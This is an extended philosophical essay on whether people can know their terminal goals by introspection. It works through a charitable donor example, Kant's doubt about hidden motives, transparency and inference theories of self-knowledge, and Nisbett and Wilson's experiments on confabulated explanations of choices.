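# Can introspection reveal an agent's actual goals?

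## What is a terminal goal, and what would it take to notice one?

People usually think they know what they are trying to achieve. A student who stays up late can say that she wants to pass an exam so that she can practise medicine, and that she wants to practise medicine to help the sick. She offers helping the sick as the thing she wants for its own sake. Philosophers have long asked whether she can know this by looking inward, and psychologists have since tested parts of the question in experiments. The answer depends largely on what she means by "for its own sake", which is a more demanding claim than it sounds.

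### Desires, means and ends

A desire is the state of wanting something. On the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) also covers rival theories that start from pleasure or from judgements of goodness. A motive is a desire that helped produce a particular act. If a man wants both exercise and company, but only his desire for company got him to the gym tonight, then that desire was his motive for going.

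The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* illustrates means and ends with someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street. Together, the desire and the belief produce a new desire to go to Main Street. That desire can combine with another belief to produce a third desire, and so on down to something as simple as standing up. The desires produced this way are instrumental, meaning that the person has them because she thinks satisfying them will lead to something else she wants. Some desires must have another source, or the chain would run in a circle or go back forever. Philosophers call these desires ultimate or intrinsic.

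A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it leads to something else the agent wants. The same thing can be both. A father can want his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because he would lie awake if the child did badly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, built a small formal model that keeps the two apart. In Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), a utility function U gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and a separate function P gives the probability of each outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

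EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

In his example, a person's sister has pneumonia. The utility U is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies, and she lives with probability 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. These probabilities are also the expected utilities, so the person gives her penicillin. But U depends only on whether she lives, so penicillin is valuable only because it makes that more likely. If the person came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, they would stop wanting to give it, even though U had not changed.

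An agent can value something for its own sake and still give it up when the consequences are bad enough. Yudkowsky writes that if saving his sister's life with penicillin would make a black hole swallow the Earth, he would withhold the penicillin and cry. Her life is still a terminal goal for him, but a bigger loss outweighs it. The crying is a useful sign of a terminal goal because it shows that he still wants to save her after deciding not to. In contrast, someone who wants to give his sister penicillin only to save her would stop wanting to if he learned it would kill her.

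### Looking inward, and saying what one finds

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own current mental states that nobody else can use to learn about them, as when a person notices that a tune is starting to annoy her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimal conditions: the process must produce judgements about a mind, about one's own mind only, and about what is happening in it now or within a moment of now. Someone who sees her scowl in a mirror and concludes that she is angry has not introspected, because a bystander could have learned it the same way.

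A self-report is anything an agent says about its own states or motives. For example, "We moved here for the schools" is a self-report whether it rests on introspection, memory, or a guess about what similar parents generally do. Felt rightness is the feeling, while acting or planning to act, that one is doing the right thing. A customer who goes back to a shop to return excess change will probably have this feeling.

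### The donor

Suppose a woman gives money to a charity every month and feels that she is doing right when the payment goes out. When asked, she says her goal is to help the people who receive the money. At least three hypotheses about her goal fit what she does and feels.

- **The recipient hypothesis:** she wants the recipients to be better off, for its own sake.
- **The pleasure hypothesis:** she wants the pleasure of giving, and the recipients' welfare matters to her as a way of getting it.
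- **The admiration hypothesis:** she wants to be someone others would admire, and people admire those who give.

On the admiration hypothesis, giving is an instance of being an admirable person rather than exactly a means to being one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire of this kind a realizer desire. For example, holding one's tongue when a drunk wakes the street is itself a way of being civil. Under all three hypotheses, she can truthfully say that she wants to help. They differ over what that wish depends on, or for whose sake she has it. Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* gives a similar example from family life, in which a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own.

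Her behaviour fits all three because, in her ordinary life, the three outcomes occur together. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that donating raises the chance that the recipients are better off from 0.2 to 0.8, and does the same for her chance of feeling pleasure and her chance of being admirable. A utility function that counts only one of these outcomes gives 0.8 for donating and 0.2 for not donating, whichever outcome it counts. Even thirty years of her bank records would therefore not show an observer which function is hers.

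The feeling also fits all three. If she cares about the recipients, she feels right because she is helping them. If she is after the pleasure, the feeling may be part of what she wants. If she wants to be admirable, she feels right because for that moment she looks like the person she hopes to be.

One might think that the pleasure at least counts in favour of the pleasure hypothesis. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, argued that it does not. Eating food pleases us and swallowing a stone does not, he observed, because we already have an appetite for food. Pleasure of this sort presupposes a desire for something other than pleasure, and the donor's glow could be a by-product of getting what she wanted for the recipients. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson accepted the observation and denied that it settles anything. In their reply, which the Internet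 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* lays out, the desire for food may come before the pleasure of eating and still depend on an earlier desire for pleasure:

desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Sober and Wilson seem right about the logic. We would expect the glow whether the giver ultimately wants to help the recipients or to feel pleasure, so it doesn't support either side.

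Other people's testimony doesn't settle the question either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* recounts the biographer John Aubrey's story that Thomas Hobbes gave alms to a beggar and, when asked why, said the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing it. Francis Hutcheson, by contrast, was confident that an honest farmer would say he loved his children with no thought of benefit to himself. Both reports may be sincere, and both may even be true, since people differ and one person can have several terminal goals at once.

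### Why a craving is easier to notice

Someone craving tea feels an urge to put the kettle on, her thoughts keep returning to tea, and she finds the idea of it pleasant and its absence mildly unpleasant. She can attend to all of this as it happens, but she can't learn from it whether she wants the tea for its own sake. To learn that, she has to ask what she would want if things were different, for example if the tea had no caffeine or if drinking it no longer got her away from her desk for ten minutes.

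The donor is in the same position, with more at stake. The claim that she wants the recipients to be better off for its own sake is a claim about choices she has never faced. Suppose she could choose between two outcomes. In the first, the recipients get the help but she wrongly believes the money was wasted. In the second, they get nothing but she believes it saved them. Other things equal, she takes the first if the recipient hypothesis is true and the second if the pleasure hypothesis is true. The admiration hypothesis is harder to test, because most people would admire her for choosing real help over a pleasant illusion, so she might choose as an altruist would. To distinguish it from the recipient hypothesis, she would need a different kind of case, such as a charity that does far more good but that everyone she respects considers cold or ridiculous.

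No feeling the donor has on the day of the payment reveals her answers to these questions, because introspection concerns the present. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a voter cannot know by introspection alone that she will be depressed if her candidate loses in November, though she may know what she feels now as she pictures the loss. The donor can likewise picture the two options and notice a pull toward one of them. That pull is evidence, but she is also forecasting what she would do, in comfort and with some stake in the answer.

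Terminal goals also have no special feeling that distinguishes them from other goals. Yudkowsky remarks that "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" don't feel different in the way that sight feels different from sound, although for many people the ban is only a means to saving lives. Some philosophers do hold that an active desire has a felt quality. Even if they are right, that quality would show only that a person wants something, not whether they want it for its own sake. The point is stronger on the account that Pettit (1998) describes in *Desire*, which defines desire by its role, alongside belief, in generating action and requires no particular feeling. And a goal can persist for weeks without generating any feeling. The donor may not think of the charity between payments, but it would be strange to conclude that she had stopped caring.

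The donor may still be able to know her terminal goal. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and she may likewise already be in a state that determines how she would choose. If some process reliably connected that state to her judgements about herself, she could know her terminal goal without considering each case in turn. Philosophers disagree about whether such a process exists and what it would be.

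Even a correct answer to "would she still want it?" needs some interpretation. Suppose that giving stopped feeling good and the donor, over a year or two, stopped caring about the recipients. Pleasure may have been her goal all along, or she may have cared about the recipients for their own sake but needed the pleasure to sustain that concern. William James illustrated the second possibility with a ship that needs coal to keep going, though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

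### Kant's doubt

The classic statement of the worry comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which argues that an act has moral worth only when the agent acts from duty. Kant's cases look a good deal like the donor. A shopkeeper charges every customer, even a child, the same fair price, and his honesty is good for business. A benefactor enjoys spreading joy. Kant gives this sympathy the same standing as the inclination to honour, which also sometimes happens to produce useful acts. He prizes the person who helps because it is a duty. This adds a fourth candidate to the donor's three, since a wish to do one's duty is neither a wish for one's own benefit nor, strictly, a wish for anyone else's.

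He then denies that anyone can be certain of having acted this way. He concedes that sometimes the closest self-examination finds no motive except duty that could have been strong enough to move us to a great sacrifice. But a hidden impulse of self-love may still have been the real cause. We like to flatter ourselves with a nobler motive, and however strenuously we test ourselves, "we can never fully get behind the covert incentives".

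One argument is that a search that finds no selfish motive shows little unless it would have found one that was there. The other is that the searcher is biased because she would like a particular result. *Self-deception and self-knowledge*, a 2015 article on Kant, strongly emphasizes this bias and treats self-deception as the most characteristic obstacle to practical reasoning in finite beings like us.

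Kant rules out only complete certainty, which leaves room for good evidence. He is also asking whether duty *alone* moved the agent, and a claim that it did is much easier to doubt than the donor's claim. She claims only that the recipients' welfare is one of the things she wants for its own sake, which could be true even if she is also vain.

### Three ways to fail

Kant assumes that an underlying incentive exists within a person, waiting to be found. Without that assumption, a person who tries to find her terminal goal can fail in three ways, and it matters which one happens.

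The donor may have no access to her goal. Suppose a wish for admiration keeps her giving, but she finds no trace of it when she looks inward. Looking harder would not reveal the wish, and her statement that she wants to help must come from somewhere else, perhaps from a general idea of why people give to charity.

She may *misread a feeling* that she does have. She notices warmth when the payment goes out, but takes it for concern about the recipients when it is really satisfaction with herself. People can also mistake concern for others for self-interest. In a story that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he broke off to rescue some drowning piglets. He explained that he had done it for his own peace of mind. Perhaps he had, but he might also have cared about the pigs, felt relief when they were safe,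 and mistaken the relief for his purpose because he had a theory to defend.

Or the donor may have *no determinate goal*. The recipients' welfare, her own pleasure and the admiration have always arrived together in her life, and possibly nothing in her settles which she would choose if she could have only one. The argument that chains of means must end somewhere shows that some of her desires do not come from reasoning about means, but those desires may not be definite enough to pick out one of the three.

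In a first-person account, one woman describes belonging to a community that prized having large terminal goals and working backwards from them. Over about two years, friends kept asking her what hers were, and she would stammer something and then go off to try to come up with some. She wrote that she could have given an answer that won approval, but it would have misdescribed her thinking. Qualities she wanted to have, such as loyalty, guided her instead. Loyalty had kept her in jobs and friendships that did not look like the best use of her time.

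Her account is a self-report, so we cannot tell from it whether she lacked a terminal goal or had one she could not access. She may also have had a terminal goal all along, to be a certain kind of person, and failed to recognise it because her friends were asking her to name a state of the world she wanted to bring about.

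## By what method do people know what they want?

The woman whose friends kept asking for her terminal goals presumably had no trouble knowing when she wanted lunch. Philosophers have several rival accounts of how people know what they want. They developed most of these with everyday desires in mind, such as wanting lunch or tea, or preferring one restaurant to another. They seldom ask whether the methods they describe would also tell someone what she wants for its own sake.

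Any account must explain two facts, which Alex Byrne distinguishes in *Knowing What I Want*. People know their own desires in a way that nobody else can use, which he calls peculiar access. Their beliefs about their own desires are also more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's, which he calls privileged access. When Jim, an office worker in Byrne's examples, says he wants a cup of tea, we would hardly dispute it, and he earns our trust by then drinking the tea and looking satisfied. But if Jim said he wanted to run the company, or to stay single for ever, it would be normal to wonder whether he really did. The donor's claim that she wants to help the recipients for their own sake is more like these claims than the one about tea, because she can't confirm it with such a simple act.

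### Inner observation

The oldest account takes the word "introspection" literally. John Locke thought that the mind perceives its own operations much as it perceives things outside it, and he was willing to call this an internal sense. The twentieth-century philosopher David Armstrong proposed that the brain scans itself. The scanner registers a desire, and the person then believes that she has it. Each scanner monitors only its own brain, which explains peculiar access, and it usually works, which explains privileged access. Armstrong also argued that some such process must exist. According to Brie Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, his reason was that people could not direct their thinking towards a purpose without some way of knowing their current state of mind.

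Byrne calls this account extravagant because it needs a special faculty that we don't use to learn about anything else. He also argues that if people used a scanner for sensations and another method for beliefs, a broken scanner should leave someone who knows what she believes but can tell that her shin itches only by noticing that she is scratching it. No such patient seems to have been found. This is an argument against mixing methods, so it doesn't count against the view that people use the scanner for all their mental states.

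Suppose the donor's scanner works perfectly and registers her desire that the recipients be better off. She has that desire under all three hypotheses, so to tell these apart the scanner would also have to register whether it depends on another desire. It could in principle do so. But the case for a scanner is based on how easily people know that they want tea, and it isn't at all easy for them to know whether one of their desires depends on another.

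### Looking outward

Gareth Evans suggested in 1982 that people look outward, not inward, even to find out what they believe. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things, such as armies and treaties, that you would if they asked whether there will be one. Answering a question about one's own mind by considering the world is called the transparency method.

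It sounds like a terrible way to learn about a mind, since the world contains a great many facts that any given person has never heard of. Byrne writes the method as a rule and shows why it works anyway:

If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

The rule doesn't work when applied to a colleague. There may be a coin in your pocket, but it does not follow that Pam at the next desk believes there is. The rule can hardly fail when you apply it to yourself, because you use it only if you take *p* to be true, and then you do believe *p*. It works even when *p* is false. Suppose Jim sees Pam's wet umbrella and concludes that it is raining. Even if the rain stopped an hour ago, he is right that he believes it is raining. The rule therefore explains both kinds of access and requires only the ability to reason.

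Desires are harder to identify by considering the world, because people often want what is not the case. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who favour the view that people detect their own mental states with an inner scanner, saw no plausible way to recast "What do you want to do?" as a question about the world. Richard Moran and Byrne each think there is one.

Moran replaces the question of what one feels with the question of what to feel. Krista Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, illustrates this with fear. To find out whether he fears unemployment, a man asks whether unemployment is something to be feared, weighs the reasons and makes up his mind. He then has the attitude he reports. With desire, "Do I want this?" becomes "Is this worth wanting?" Moran allows that people can learn of a desire in other ways, for instance by taking a therapist's word that they want revenge, but he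 thinks they are then estranged from the desire and that this is not the ordinary kind of self-knowledge.

Byrne's version usually needs only a snap judgement. A companion asks whether he would like the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street. He considers the food, the décor and the journey, decides that the Indian restaurant is the best option, and says that he wants to go there. Hardly any of this was about his own mind. "Best" turns out to be the wrong word, though. He would enjoy the sushi too, and he knows he wants it even though it comes second. Or suppose that he dislikes both cuisines and his companion as well, but the companion will refuse to publish his poetry if he backs out. Going is now the best thing to do, and he knows he doesn't want to. So Byrne changes "best" to "desirable", in the dictionary sense that covers what is pleasant, choice or excellent:

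If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

This rule can go wrong. Byrne imagines himself miserable on a sofa, knowing that a bicycle ride by the river would be lovely and would cheer him up, but not wanting to go. He replies that people mostly do want what they judge desirable, and that a rule can give knowledge without being infallible. The man on the sofa also does not *think* he wants to go, so he has avoided the mistake the rule would have led him to make. According to Byrne, people set the rule aside when they believe that they intend to do something incompatible with the desirable act and judge that alternative neither desirable nor better overall. The man intends to stay put, sees nothing in favour of staying, and reasons that he would be on the bicycle if he wanted to cycle.

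The donor can use Byrne's rule. She asks whether giving this month is a desirable option, sees that it is, and concludes that she wants to give. She is almost certainly right. Byrne states the rule for acts but thinks desires for other things raise no special problem, so she can also ask whether it is desirable that the recipients be better off. She sees that it is and concludes that she wants that too. So far, her conclusions are consistent with all three hypotheses.

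To go further she needs a rule that Byrne does not offer, such as "If an outcome is good in itself, believe that you want it for its own sake." She thinks about the recipients and their illnesses, judges that their recovery would be good whatever it did for her, and concludes that she wants it for its own sake. But she would make this judgement whichever hypothesis was true. A woman who gives in order to be admirable can also see that it is good when sick people recover, which is partly why people admire those who help. The donor can use the transparency method to learn what she thinks is good, but she wanted to know whether that opinion is what moves her, and the rule assumes that it is.

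Asking harder questions doesn't help. Suppose she returns to the choice between real help that she believes was wasted and a comforting illusion of help. She looks outward, asks which outcome is better, and answers that real help is. Nearly everyone would give that answer, including people who would choose the illusion. Byrne says that his paper covers knowing what one wants but not knowing what one prefers, and this choice is about preference.

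### When valuing and wanting come apart

In *Knowing Our Desires*, Lauren Ashwell challenges the link between value and desire by pointing out that people judge things valuable without wanting them. Burning her family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night, so there is something to be said for it, but she knows she has no desire to do it. People also want things they don't judge valuable, such as another drink when they have had enough. Transparency theorists can account for the drink by weakening "valuable" to mean only that there is something to be said for the thing. But that creates more cases like the photographs, because there is something to be said for almost anything.

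Ashwell also gives a variant of the sofa case in which the sofa is comfortable. Staying is now desirable too, so Byrne's condition for setting the rule aside no longer holds, yet the man may still know that he doesn't want to cycle. She also objects that Byrne has the order wrong even in the original case. If nothing about staying is desirable, the only reason the man can give for intending to stay is that he doesn't want to cycle, so he must know what he wants before he can know what he intends.

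Michael Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defends the method by taking the relevant judgement to be about what is desirable all things considered. He thinks learning the tuba would be good in some ways and bad in others, but he judges it undesirable on the whole and does not want to do it. The man on the comfortable sofa may similarly think cycling desirable in some respects but not on balance. Roche adds that mismatches between desire and judgement are memorable because they are unusual. The two usually match, as when people want their children to be healthy and their mechanic to be competent, and judge both desirable.

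This seems right as far as it goes, but Roche's treatment of the remaining mismatches raises a problem for the donor. His character Sinclair has decided that he urgently needs to give up smoking and judges a cigarette undesirable all things considered, yet he keeps checking his watch before the break and picturing a cigarette. Roche suggests that Sinclair may have only an urge, which falls short of a desire. Or he may really want the cigarette and know it by inference from such evidence, in which case the inference bypasses or overrides the transparency method. On this second reading, Sinclair relies on inference rather than transparency when his judgement and desire conflict, so the donor would need to know whether hers conflict before she could know which method to trust.

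Roche also argues that judgements and desires usually agree because the same features of a person influence both. His interest in philosophical puzzles about personal identity makes him both want to watch the television series *Severance* and judge that watching it would be desirable. In the donor's case, a wish to be admirable could lead her both to judge that helping is desirable and to want to help. Her judgement and desire would then agree, and she would correctly conclude by this method that she wants to help, but she would learn nothing about the wish behind both.

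The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen proposes a tighter link between evaluative judgement and motivation. He argues that the transparency method works because a person who judges something good is thereby moved towards it. Roche treats the connection as merely causal. If Suikkanen is right, the donor's judgement guarantees some motivation, but that motivation could be weak, and she might give mainly from a stronger wish for admiration. Someone might reply that judging a thing good *in itself* guarantees desiring it for its own sake. But then any doubt about whether she has the desire is also a doubt about whether she really makes the judgement, however readily she says the words.

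Ashwell herself suggests that transparency theorists should start from how things *appear*. Her dentist tells her that flossing is desirable and she believes him, but flossing does not seem attractive to her. Another glass of wine does, although she judges that it would be a bad idea. On this projective account, a chocolate cake looks tasty in much the way that it looks brown, and people learn what they want from this apparent desirability. The account handles mismatches between desire and judgment well, because a thing can look good to someone who judges it bad, just as two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal.

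Ashwell then finds two faults in it. First, appearances of desirability seem to go with liking, and some research suggests that different physical systems underlie liking a thing and being motivated to get it. Someone could therefore find a thing attractive and know that she has no motivation to get it. Ashwell concludes that people must attend partly to themselves to notice their motivation. Second, children recognise at about two and a half that different people want different things, although they do not usually contrast their own beliefs with other people's until after three. If desirability looked like an objective property of the cake, small children should assume that everyone wants cake. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, argues that Moran, Byrne and Ashwell all fail, either to explain why people are authorities on their own desires or to keep the method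 directed outward.

The projective account has the donor consider whether helping strikes her as attractive. If it does, that is better evidence of a present desire than her agreeing that charities are worthwhile. But helping would also look attractive to someone who saw it as a chance to be admirable, and people do not always notice which feature of a thing makes it look good.

Eric Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, rejects the transparency account for desires connected with pleasure. He describes three ways in which a woman, Issa, might come to go to the freezer. In the first, her roommate Rudy tells her that ice cream always makes her happy. In the second, she feels listless and has good evidence from past episodes that ice cream helps. In the third, she wakes at night craving ice cream and goes to the kitchen. Issa may know in all three cases that ice cream will satisfy her, but Marcus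 thinks that only in the third is she acting on a desire for it in the ordinary sense. No inference, from the world or from her own moods, would put her "inside" the desire. Wanting ice cream in this way means imagining eating it with pleasure, and she knows what she wants because the pleasure already presents the ice cream as its source.

Marcus treats desires that come from judging that something ought to be done as a separate kind. When he divides the breakfast bacon between his children with a ruler, he knows he wants an even split because he knows he has judged it fair. If the donor's desire is like this one, she is again relying on her opinion of what is right. If it is like Issa's, she knows it through pleasure at the thought of the recipients recovering. As Butler saw, someone who wants them to recover for their own sake would be pleased by that thought too. Marcus also requires that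 the thing wanted, when it comes, bring the pleasure the person looked forward to. This requirement works for a desire for ice cream, but it leaves out the case the donor most needs to consider, in which the recipients recover and she never hears of it.

### Inference from what comes to mind

Lawlor's paper begins with a young woman, Katherine, watching her son asleep in his crib. The words "have another" come into her head and startle her. She can't tell whether this is an instruction, a question or the end of some deliberation she had not noticed. She begins to pay attention. Putting away clothes that her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. An acquaintance announces a pregnancy, and Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries saying "I think I want another" to see whether it seems right. If it doesn't, she may go back over the scenes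 that keep occurring to her, deliberately imagine them in more detail, and ask why she keeps thinking about having another child. She may also act for a while as if the answer were yes, for example by keeping the baby clothes.

Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation. Katherine treats her feelings, mental images and inner speech as effects, and infers the desire that best explains them. Lawlor says people can do this quickly, and that it is one of many ways to know what they want. Someone who wants a cold drink, for example, may simply know it. When Katherine gets the answer right, the desire typically explains why these scenes have been occupying her, and the scenes change, so that she begins to feel anticipation and wonders how they would manage with two.

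Neither a life that fits the answer nor a feeling of being settled proves that a person is right about what she wants. Some people find not knowing so uncomfortable that they cling to the first answer they think of and arrange their lives to fit it. Feeling settled shows that a person can live with an answer, but she might have been able to live with a false one too.

In one version of the story, Katherine learns something that she seems unlikely to learn from a scanner or Byrne's rule. She notices that all her imaginings are about a child just like the one she has, and finds herself wanting to freeze him in time. She concludes that she really wants to have *him* all over again. Thoughts of a baby did attract her, but she had been wrong about what attracted her in them. She separated two desires that had looked like one by attending to which details mattered.

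The donor can try the same thing. She can notice whether her thoughts return to the recipients or to the moment when a friend finds out how much she gives. She can imagine a full clinic without her name on it, then an empty one with her name on it, and see which she lingers over. Of the accounts considered here, this is the only one whose ordinary procedure includes varying the case, which is necessary for identifying terminal goals. She still has to interpret the result, because a daydream in which a recovered patient thanks her fits all three hypotheses. And if she finds the scene without her name a little flat, she may want the credit, or she may simply find it harder to picture people she has never met.

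Lawlor speculates that the method works because attention is limited, and people are more likely to act on a desire that causes vivid, coherent images. If so, the images show which desires are good at capturing attention. A desire may capture attention because its object matters for its own sake or because it is an urgent means to something else. For example, someone may think about money all day because they are saving for a house.

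### Reading oneself as one reads others

Peter Carruthers goes further than Lawlor. Roche lists him among the philosophers who hold that people know their own minds through mindreading, the capacity for working out what other people think and want. On this view, mindreading has direct access to sensory states, including mental images and inner speech, but not to attitudes like desire. People work out their own desires by interpreting the available evidence, including their behaviour and circumstances, with the same general understanding of people that they apply to strangers.

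In the donor's case, the evidence would include the monthly payment, the warm feeling and the sentence "I just want to help them" that she hears in her head. Her mindreading faculty combines these with what she knows about why people give to charity, and she comes to believe that her goal is to help. If the interpretation is quick enough, it will seem to her that she observed this goal directly. By the definition of introspection used so far, she introspects the sentence and the warmth but only infers the desire.

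This account predicts that where the evidence is thin, people will mistakenly fill the gap with general beliefs about people, and the result will feel like any other self-knowledge. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a false account of their own reasons without realising that it is a guess, and experiments have shown people doing this. Confabulation does not prove that Carruthers is right. Alvin Goldman, who believes in an inner sense, accepts that people also mindread themselves and explains their mistakes that way. He and Carruthers can agree about the cause of every mistake and still disagree about whether people use an inner sense when they are right.

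If Carruthers is right, the donor knows her terminal goal about as well as a good observer who had followed her around and could also hear her inner speech. Her inner speech gives her more evidence than her bank records would, but it needs interpreting too. A woman who wanted to be admirable might well tell herself "I just want to help them", since that is how an admirable person would think.

### Making up one's mind

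Some philosophers reject the separation assumed so far between the donor's desire and the donor's knowledge of it. Lawlor describes Charles Taylor's view that how people interpret their emotions, and the desires connected to them, partly determines what those emotions and desires are. On this view, a woman who comes to understand her restlessness as homesickness begins to want something more definite as a result. Taylor thinks a new description can change people's feelings only if they come to see and feel that it is right.

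Gertler uses "agentialism" for the view that, in the central cases, people are entitled to their beliefs about their own attitudes because they can shape those attitudes by reasoning. Moran and Tyler Burge are both agentialists. When someone avows an attitude, she commits herself to it and becomes answerable for it. To show what goes wrong when reasoning doesn't shape an attitude, Burge describes a juror who knows that he believes the defendant is guilty. The juror then realises that the evidence is weak, but his belief doesn't change, and he has to find some way to get rid of it. Burge thinks the juror knows his belief only as an observer would.

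Gertler replies as an empiricist, who thinks self-knowledge rests on things like evidence and reliable processes. She develops Burge's example into a pair of jurors. When the first juror sees that the evidence is weak, she immediately stops believing the defendant is guilty. The second has to repeatedly picture the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime until his belief fades. Gertler compares him to a Marine corporal learning to use a prosthetic arm. To bend the elbow, the corporal has to think about contracting a biceps he no longer has, whereas before his injury he simply bent it. Unlike the second juror, the first can respond to her reasons directly. Gertler argues that she could have this ability even if she knew about her belief purely from evidence. Agency would then be a matter of how people *change* their attitudes, and would leave open how they know about them.

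Her reply seems right, and it matters more for desires than for the beliefs and intentions at the centre of that dispute. A juror who sees that the evidence is weak has usually already stopped believing, but a man who sees that cycling would be good may still stay on the sofa. Lawlor makes a related objection to Moran, that what to want and what one wants are different questions. A person can decide that something is not worth wanting and still wonder whether she wants it.

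When the donor sincerely says "I want them to be better off for their own sake", she may be committing herself to that goal as well as reporting a desire. She and others can then hold her to it. If she learns that the clinic has closed and keeps paying because she likes to, she has failed to meet that commitment. Over the years, the commitment may even produce the desire, if she keeps asking what would help and acts on the answer. But a commitment made today can't change why she set up the payment thirty years ago, which may have been because someone she admired was watching. Whether endorsing a desire makes it more truly hers is a separate question.

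## How accurate are people about why they acted?

The donor can say why she set up the payment thirty years ago, but nobody can check her answer. Psychologists can check such answers when they supply the cause themselves. They change one feature of a situation for some participants but not others, measure its effect, and then ask people what influenced them. If the change had a large effect and hardly anyone mentions it, their explanations have left out something that influenced them.

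Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments like this and added several of their own. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their choices, evaluations and solutions to problems. On their account, people explain a choice by considering what would plausibly lead to it, using theories they mostly share with those around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. Their explanations are sometimes right, because many of these theories are true, but they produce the right ones in the same way as the false ones, which are called confabulations.

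Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows what she is attending to and what sensations she has, and that she knows her emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They called this content, and contrasted it with the process that produces it. If you ask someone for his mother's maiden name, it comes to him, but he usually can't say how. One acquaintance of theirs insisted that he could, saying he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was also his mother's maiden name. But that doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

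They would therefore agree that the donor knows she plans to give and that she thinks well of the charity, but they would deny that she can observe what produces the plan.

### Stockings, shocks and bystanders

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position could have affected them, nearly all said no, and they usually seemed to find the question strange. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, while trying to influence people with the smell of the stockings.

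An earlier experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter used electric shocks of steadily increasing strength. The experimenters first gave some participants a placebo pill and told them it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Shocks often cause the same symptoms, so the experimenters expected these participants to blame the pill and tolerate stronger shocks. They took four times as much current as participants who could blame only the shocks. An interviewer then asked each participant who had taken the pill why he had taken more shock than average. A typical participant said he used to build radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the interviewer explained the theory, participants typically found it interesting and thought it probably applied to other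 people.

This evidence comes from only twelve interviews, and the experimenters may have been wrong about how the pill worked. Nisbett and Wilson answered the second concern by arguing that, whatever went on in the participants' minds, something about what the experimenters told them changed their behavior, and the participants didn't mention it in their explanations.

People also credit influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked 75 male students to predict how much shock they would take in an experiment. Some read a description promising that the shocks would do "no permanent damage", and others read one without that phrase. The phrase made no difference to their predictions, but most of those who had read it said it had affected them, and more than 80% of these said it had made them willing to take more.

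The research closest to the donor's case is Bibb Latané and John Darley's work on helping. They found that the more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely any one of them is to help. When they asked participants, in every way they could think of, whether the presence of other people had influenced them, participants kept saying that it had not. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people may be strongly motivated to deny that something so trivial could affect whether they helped a person in distress, so these denials are weaker evidence of ignorance than the answers about stockings.

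This evidence doesn't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They added that their own predictions about which influences would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports. That makes the bias less serious, but a handful of contrived situations is still not a fair sample of human choices.

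### Would a stranger have given the same explanation?

Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that such a man merely asks himself why people enjoy parties. They suggested that the only private information he consults is whether his six worst enemies were there. If they are right, someone who wasn't at the party should be able to explain his enjoyment about as well as he can.

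Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor. They varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, as having an excellent academic record, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and as having been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how these five factors had influenced her ratings. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, said only how each factor would influence them if they knew of it.

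The researchers then correlated the answers. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
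| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers correctly explained their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows that academic success ought to count, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other ratings, the readers' explanations had little to do with what had influenced the ratings, yet still closely resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a correct explanation as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

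Agreement with observers does not show that the readers were guessing. The two groups could have reached the same answer in different ways, just as one person can tell that it is noon from a clock and another from the sun. Adair and Spinner (1981) objected in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that relying on the similarity between the two groups confounds the test. They also thought that participants in several of the studies could have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected.

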